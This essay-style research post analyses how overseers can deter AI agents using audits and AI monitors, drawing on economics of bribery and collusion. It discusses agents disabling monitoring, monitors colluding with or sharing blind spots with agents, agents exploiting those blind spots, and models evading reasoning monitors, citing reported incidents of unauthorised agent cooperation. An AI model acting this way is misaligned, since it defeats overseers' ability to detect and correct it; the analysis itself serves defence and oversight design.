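An audit rate of 5% deters nobody if the overseer doesn't carry out the audits. The overseer may be tempted to skip them to save money, or may fall behind because capable agents do more work and human reviewers don't speed up to match. If the agent completes 100,000 tasks while the overseer can complete only 50 audits, *pd* falls to 0.0004, and the loss needed to deter the agent rises to about 2,500 times the gain. AI auditors could keep up with the volume, but they might hide what they find.

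An agent can also interfere with the checks. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an internal agent had disabled security alerts after misreading an instruction, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* in The Straits Times. OpenAI said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation and was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

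Whether an agent turns off a check by mistake or on purpose may not matter much for deterrence at first, because the chance of detection is zero while the check is off. But the motive does affect the remedy. Clearer instructions and tighter permissions should prevent most mistakes, while an agent that wants to avoid monitoring will look for another way.

The overseer can protect itself against both by having work stop automatically whenever monitoring is absent. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* reports that OpenAI plans to require a safety case for each agent's workload, meaning an argument with evidence that the work is safe enough to run. OpenAI plans to automatically terminate any workload without a valid safety case, and to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring.

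The same rule could apply to audits. If the overseer expects 1,000 complete records and receives 990, it can treat each of the ten missing records as a violation without proving what happened on those tasks. An agent that deletes evidence of a small offence then brings on a sanction it might otherwise have escaped. Auditors can count records far more reliably than they can judge whether complicated work is honest, and counting doesn't get harder as agents become more capable. But the program that counts the records and stops the work must be out of the agent's reach, and the overseer has to resist switching it off when false alarms delay an urgent project.

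## Collusion between a monitor and the system it monitors

An overseer with too much work to review can hand the reviewing to another AI system, called a monitor. The monitor reads what the agent does and reports any violations, and the overseer acts on the reports. But the monitor might collude with the agent by not reporting a violation it detects, either because the agent has given it a reason not to or because the two systems reason in similar ways. Collusion lowers the detection probability *d* in the deterrence condition, and the overseer may not notice, because the monitor also reports nothing when the agent commits no violations.

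### The price of an honest monitor

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole described a three-tier organisation. A principal wants something done, an agent does it and knows things that the principal doesn't, and a supervisor learns some of what the agent knows and reports to the principal. The agent can pay the supervisor to conceal what the supervisor has learned. Tirole found that supervision is still worth having when the two can collude, but it costs more. For AI, the principal is the overseer, the supervisor is the monitor, and the agent is the system being monitored.

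*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) gives a version in which the monitor always sees whether the agent has committed a violation and can destroy the evidence for a bribe. The overseer sometimes discovers, perhaps through a tip-off or a recheck, that a report was false. By then it is too late to punish the agent, but the overseer can fire the monitor, which loses its wage.

Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation and loses 20 if prosecuted, and the overseer detects one in four false reports. If the monitor couldn't take bribes, the agent would expect to gain 10 and lose 20, so it would comply. The monitor would have no reason to lie, so the overseer wouldn't have to pay it extra to be honest.

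If the agent can bribe the monitor, the overseer has to pay the monitor enough to keep it honest. A monitor with a wage of *w* loses *w*/4 on average by lying, so it accepts any bribe larger than that. The agent can offer up to 10 before the violation stops being worthwhile. To rule out a profitable bribe, the overseer has to make *w*/4 at least 10, which means a wage of at least 40. The monitor's expected loss from lying has to match what the agent can gain with its help, so the wage must be higher when violations are more profitable to the agent or false reports are harder to discover.

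### A wage that only the monitor knows

Bribery requires the two sides to agree on a price. In 1997 Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed that this is harder when each knows something that the other doesn't. Ortner and Chassang suggest that the overseer can create such a secret by choosing each monitor's wage at random and telling only that monitor what it is.

Suppose the overseer tosses a coin for each monitor and pays it either 40 or nothing. The agent knows about the coin but not how it landed. If the agent offers a tiny bribe, only an unpaid monitor accepts. Half the time the agent gains 10, and half the time the monitor reports it and it loses 10 overall, so it gains nothing on average. If the agent offers slightly more than 10, every monitor accepts, but the bribe uses up the whole gain. Either way, the agent no longer profits from the violation, and the average wage is 20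 instead of 40.

Spreading the wages out saves even more. In the cheapest scheme, the share of monitors with a wage of *w* or less is

(20 − 10)/(20 − *w*/4),

for wages from 0 to 40. Half of the monitors get nothing, the others get various amounts up to 40, and the average is about 12.3. In this simple setting, Ortner and Chassang calculate that random wages save more than 50% whenever prosecution costs the agent at least twice what it gains.

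They compare the scheme to Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors could no longer assume that an inspector would accept the usual bribe.

The overseer could also pay every monitor the same and vary how closely it checks their reports. Ortner and Chassang suggest this as a fairer option, since it hardly affects monitors that report honestly. It also seems easier to apply to AI monitors, which don't earn wages but can lose reward in training or be withdrawn from use. Either way, the overseer has to stick to the announced odds, and the monitor must be unable to prove to the agent what it stands to lose. The agent has reason to doubt the monitor's word, because a monitor with little at stake could demand a larger bribe by claiming to have a lot at stake. But an AI monitor might be able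 to forward its actual instructions to the agent, so the overseer would have to prevent that.

Random wages can backfire if monitors already differ in ways that the agent can't see. Suppose 90% of monitors need an extra 10 to overcome their scruples about lying and the rest have none. A violation is now worth 15 to the agent, and prosecution still costs 20. With a fixed wage of 20, lying costs a monitor 5 on average, so the agent has to offer 15 to win over the scrupulous majority, which leaves it no profit. If the overseer instead pays half of the monitors 40 and the other half nothing, a bribe of just over 10 is enough for all the unpaid monitors and for a tenth of the paid ones, or 55% in total. The agent's average gain is then about

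15 − 20 + 0.55 × (20 − 10) = 0.5,

so the violation pays. The agent was already unsure which monitors had scruples, and the random wages gave it a large group that it could afford to bribe.

An overseer rarely knows how reluctance to take bribes varies among its monitors. The number of reports is also a poor guide to whether a scheme is working, because fewer reports could mean fewer violations or more successful bribes. Ortner and Chassang show that an overseer can still reduce violations if its monitors already have different wages. It compares how often monitors at each wage report violations, then shifts the mix of wages slightly towards the one that would produce more reports if agents kept behaving as they do now.

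### Making a bribe a bad bargain

A secret can deter collusion more strongly if it also affects what the agent gains from the lie. In an example from von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, a company wants to build a branch at the better of two sites. A manager knows which site is better but would personally gain 10 from the other one. A supervisor also knows, and both must submit the same report or face a large penalty. The company picks one of three contracts at random, each with its own payments to the two of them, and tells only the supervisor which one applies. If the first site is better and they both name the second, their payoffs change as follows, compared with telling the truth and before any bribe:

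| Contract | Manager's gain from the lie | Supervisor's gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 32 | −11 |
| C | −12 | 11 |

No bribe is profitable for the manager. If the supervisor always went along with the lie, the manager would gain 10 on average before paying any bribe. But the supervisor is most willing to go along under contract C, where the lie costs the manager 12. If the manager offers a bribe of 5, the supervisor accepts under contracts A and C, and the manager loses 4 on average. The supervisor accepts under contract B only if the bribe is more than 11. The manager would then pay that much under every contract, for an average gain of only 10.

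The manager is like a buyer in George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, who has to worry that a seller is keen to sell because the car is a lemon. Von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that this kind of contract can remove the cost of collusion, so that an overseer can achieve any outcome it could have achieved if the supervisor's information were public, without paying more on average.

The result is stronger than Ortner and Chassang's because the overseer controls the payments to both sides. It also requires more of the overseer, who must know what both sides value and how much. A developer may not know this about an AI model.

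### Silencing a monitor with threats

An agent that has nothing to offer might threaten its monitor instead. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, consider an overseer that intervenes mostly when the monitor reports a violation. When the overseer intervenes, the agent knows that the monitor probably reported the violation, so it can threaten harsh retaliation after any intervention. The threat keeps the monitor silent, so the agent seldom has to carry it out.

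The overseer can protect the monitor by sometimes intervening when it has reported nothing. Suppose the overseer investigates 30% of the agents that a monitor reports and 10% of those it doesn't. Silence then lowers the monitor's risk of retaliation only from 30% to 10%, and the agent would have to retaliate fairly often to keep its threat credible. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise overseers to find a ratio between the two rates at which monitors are willing to report, then raise both rates in proportion.

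Random audits already provide cover for a monitor that reports an agent, since the audited agent can't tell whether it was reported or selected at random. Retaliation could arise among AI systems that take turns reviewing one another's work, because an agent that receives a bad report can later give one in return.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence that an overseer can make corrupt monitors honest comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Many industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

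The researchers and the state regulator changed the audit rules for about half of 473 plants over two years. At those plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians later repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they were.

Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, when the true levels were typically higher. Under the new rules, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, averaged across pollutants.

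The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment may have broken up comfortable relationships between auditors and plants, central pay removed the auditors' reason to please the plant, and repeat measurements made lying risky. None of these changes required a secret wage. The auditors knew the rules and knew that someone might check their readings, but they didn't know which ones.

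If the team that wants to release an AI agent also chooses the monitor and decides whether to keep it, the team is in much the same position as a plant that hires its own auditor. Giving those decisions to someone else would be the obvious counterpart of paying auditors centrally.

### Copies with the same blind spots

Human auditors and the polluters they inspect are different people with different interests. An AI monitor, however, may be a copy of the agent it monitors, because the developer's most capable model is often the best available judge of difficult work. The copy has the same weights as the agent, so it is likely to miss some of the violations that the agent wouldn't recognise either.

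Different models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

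More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two of average accuracy. Choosing a less accurate monitor may therefore increase independence more than buying one from another company, but a less accurate monitor would have its own drawbacks.

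Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common, so raw agreement overstates how alike they are. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

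where the expected figure is what two independent models with the same accuracy would produce. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy had more similar mistakes, although the comparison included only models from different developers.

Similarity also affects how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

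Kim and colleagues explain how a monitor can pass a system's mistakes without any loyalty to it. A judge that treats its own answer as correct passes every wrong answer that matches it. It overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrates models that are more accurate. An exact copy of the agent that always gave the same answer would pass every mistake the agent made.

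Both studies tested old models on multiple-choice questions, a task very different from reviewing an agent's work. Goel and colleagues also note that they didn't show the correlations they found to be causal. But shared blind spots matter even if the monitor isn't biased in the agent's favour, because the agent can exploit them. Suppose there are 100 kinds of violation and the monitor recognises 80 of them. An overseer that tests the monitor on random examples will estimate *d* at 0.8. An agent that is a copy of the monitor can check which violations it would notice itself and commit only the other 20 kinds, for which *d* is zero.

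### Copies with the same goal

A monitor that notices a violation might stay silent because it has the same goal as the agent. Sharing weights doesn't guarantee a shared goal. If each copy aims only to raise its own score, a copy that earns points by finding violations has as much reason to report the agent as any other monitor would. If both aim for the same outcome in the world, the monitor gains whenever the agent does, so the agent doesn't need to offer it anything to stay silent.

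Secret wages are much less useful against copies that share a goal. In the coin-toss scheme, the agent didn't know what bribe to offer, but copies that care about their combined total don't need to agree on a bribe. A violation brings them 10, and the monitor loses 5 on average by lying, so together they gain 5. Even a monitor with a wage of 40 stays silent, because lying costs it 10 and saves the agent 20. To deter them, the overseer would have to raise the average wage to 40, as much as a fixed wage would cost. No wage would deter copies that don't care about wages at all. Von Negenborn and Pollrich's contracts are also weak against shared goals. Adding the two columns of the table gives gains of 10, 21 and −1, so a manager and supervisor who pooled their payoffs would gain 10 on average from always lying.

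Whether copies could coordinate in secret also depends on what they need to agree on. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models in simple cooperative games without letting them agree on a plan. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess adds 10 to the pair's score and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which doesn't affect the score, but she and Bob have no agreed code. She can also remove a wall to let Bob see the animal, which subtracts 5. Without a code, the sensible choice is to remove the wall and settle for a total of 5.

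The models often made up a code and assumed their partner would find it natural. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so it did well with a copy of itself and badly with other models. In most cases, though, playing with a copy didn't solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical instance, it removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of about 75%. It switched the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. More capable models weren't reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

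This is reassuring about schemes that need a private code, such as a monitor that approves work only if it contains a hidden mark, but less so about silence. A monitor can protect the agent by leaving a violation out of its report, and the agent doesn't have to do anything. This kind of collusion requires the two copies to have similar goals far more than it requires skill at coordination.

AI agents have already cooperated without authorisation, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026, TechSpot reported that OpenAI agents had also used an obscure German wiki as a message board. OpenAI described this as separate from the July breach. In both cases, agents helped one another with a task, which is different from a monitor protecting an agent it was supposed to check.

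Some evidence is closer to that situation. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites earlier work that found collusion among AI trading agents, among agents that review one another's work, and in agents trained against an overseer. But in much of the research on coordination, researchers tell the models to coordinate. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for this, and *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), which asks isolated copies to play a word game together, warns against assuming that models would do the same in ordinary use.

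In the market experiments of *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), warning models that someone was watching generally reduced collusion only slightly. One agent whose prompt hinted at collusion colluded significantly more when the researchers told it that they would monitor its thoughts.

### Remedies when copies can predict each other

Using a different model as the monitor makes a shared goal less likely, and it stops the agent from finding the monitor's blind spots by examining its own. But the two models may still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. An overseer should measure how much two models' mistakes overlap before relying on one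 to check the other. The overseer may also have to accept a weaker monitor, which will miss more violations even if its mistakes are independent of the agent's.

Human organisations rotate staff so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they inspect, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists this among the tools that AI developers might adapt. But random pairing works only if the monitors differ. If every monitor is a copy of the agent, it makes no difference which copy gets the job. Suppose instead that 10% of the monitors are independent and catch 80% of violations, while the rest are copies and catch none. If the overseer assigns a monitor to each task at random after the agent has acted, the agent can't predict which monitor it will get, even if it can predict exactly what each would do. In this case *d*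 is 0.08, and a sanction of 11.5 times the gain is enough to deter the agent. If half of the monitors are independent, 1.5 times the gain is enough.

The overseer can also plant known violations and count how many the monitor reports, but this remedy is more fragile. A monitor that secretly ignored one violation in 20 at random would miss at least one of 60 planted ones about 95% of the time, so the method can expose even occasional collusion if an honest monitor would catch all 60. But planted violations are hidden tests of the monitor and have the same weaknesses as other hidden tests. A monitor that is a copy of the agent may be unusually good at telling whether the agent would really have done something, so it could report the planted violations and ignore the real ones. The overseer could reuse real violations from earlier audits, but these would mostly be kinds that its auditors already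 know how to find.

The overseer can avoid this problem by rechecking real work, as the technicians in Gujarat did. After the monitor gives its verdict, the overseer picks some of the cleared tasks at random and has an independent auditor check them. The auditor can't be another copy of the same model. If the monitor hides everything, the rechecks still work like ordinary random audits at the same rate, so collusion can make the monitor useless but can't leave the overseer worse off than having no monitor.

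A secret, randomly drawn wage for the monitor still works against collusion when the agent can simulate the monitor. The simulation shows the agent how the monitor would respond to each possible wage, which Ortner and Chassang already assume the agent knows, but not which wage was drawn. The scheme fails if the agent and monitor are copies that share a goal, because it depends on each copy caring about its own reward.

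Leniency depends on the same condition. Competition authorities let the first cartel member to confess escape punishment, so each member has a reason to betray the others. The European truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way, according to Idowu and colleagues, who suggest a similar amnesty for AI agents. Two copies of a model that each care about their own reward might both rush to confess. If they share a goal, each can predict that the other will stay silent, and the amnesty gives neither a reason to confess.

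Sanctions on a colluding monitor are also hard to enforce because a model has no fixed identity. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change a sanctioned model slightly and release it under a new name with a clean record. They do cite simulations in which penalties almost eliminated collusion between simple pricing programs, but those programs learned directly from the penalty and had no other goal.

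### Looking for collusion inside a model

An overseer could also try to detect collusion directly by reading the monitor's written reasoning. But GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. The overseer could instead use a probe on a model's internal activations. Published probes have separated colluding groups of agents from honest ones almost perfectly.

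Mohsin and Rahman argue that those results are misleading. In the earlier studies, researchers told every colluding agent to collude and gave no honest agent that instruction, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. To check this, Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees that discuss two options and then vote, with some members secretly trying to get the worse one chosen. They added agents that received the same instruction to collude but refused.

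One published probe couldn't tell the colluders from the refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. A reconstruction of another method flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. The study's own best probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the agents could no longer see the instruction.

The timing of the test can also inflate the results. A rule that only checked for votes for the worse option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Comparisons with monitors that read only the conversation can be misleading too, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued for the worse option in public, so there was often nothing for those monitors to find.

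The decision to collude leaves some trace that probes can detect. When Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same prompt and let them choose whether to collude, a probe trained on those choices distinguished the agents that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.73, even with the instruction removed. When they trained the goal of colluding into the agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it, their probes identified the colluders with an AUROC of 0.995. The second case more closely resembles a monitor and an agent that share a goal from training, but a goal that researchers add on purpose may be easier to detect than one that develops by accident.

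The probe trained on free choices caught 45% of the attempts when the researchers set it to raise false alarms in 1% of honest groups. If one group in 1,000 colludes, then among 100,000 groups the probe would catch 45 of the 100 that collude and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be right. Colluders may also adapt. Mohsin and Rahman cite a study in which a probe with a fixed threshold caught fewer colluders after the researchers warned them about it. A probe like this can't justify a sanction on its own, but it could help an overseer that already rechecks verdicts at random decide which monitors' verdicts to recheck more often.
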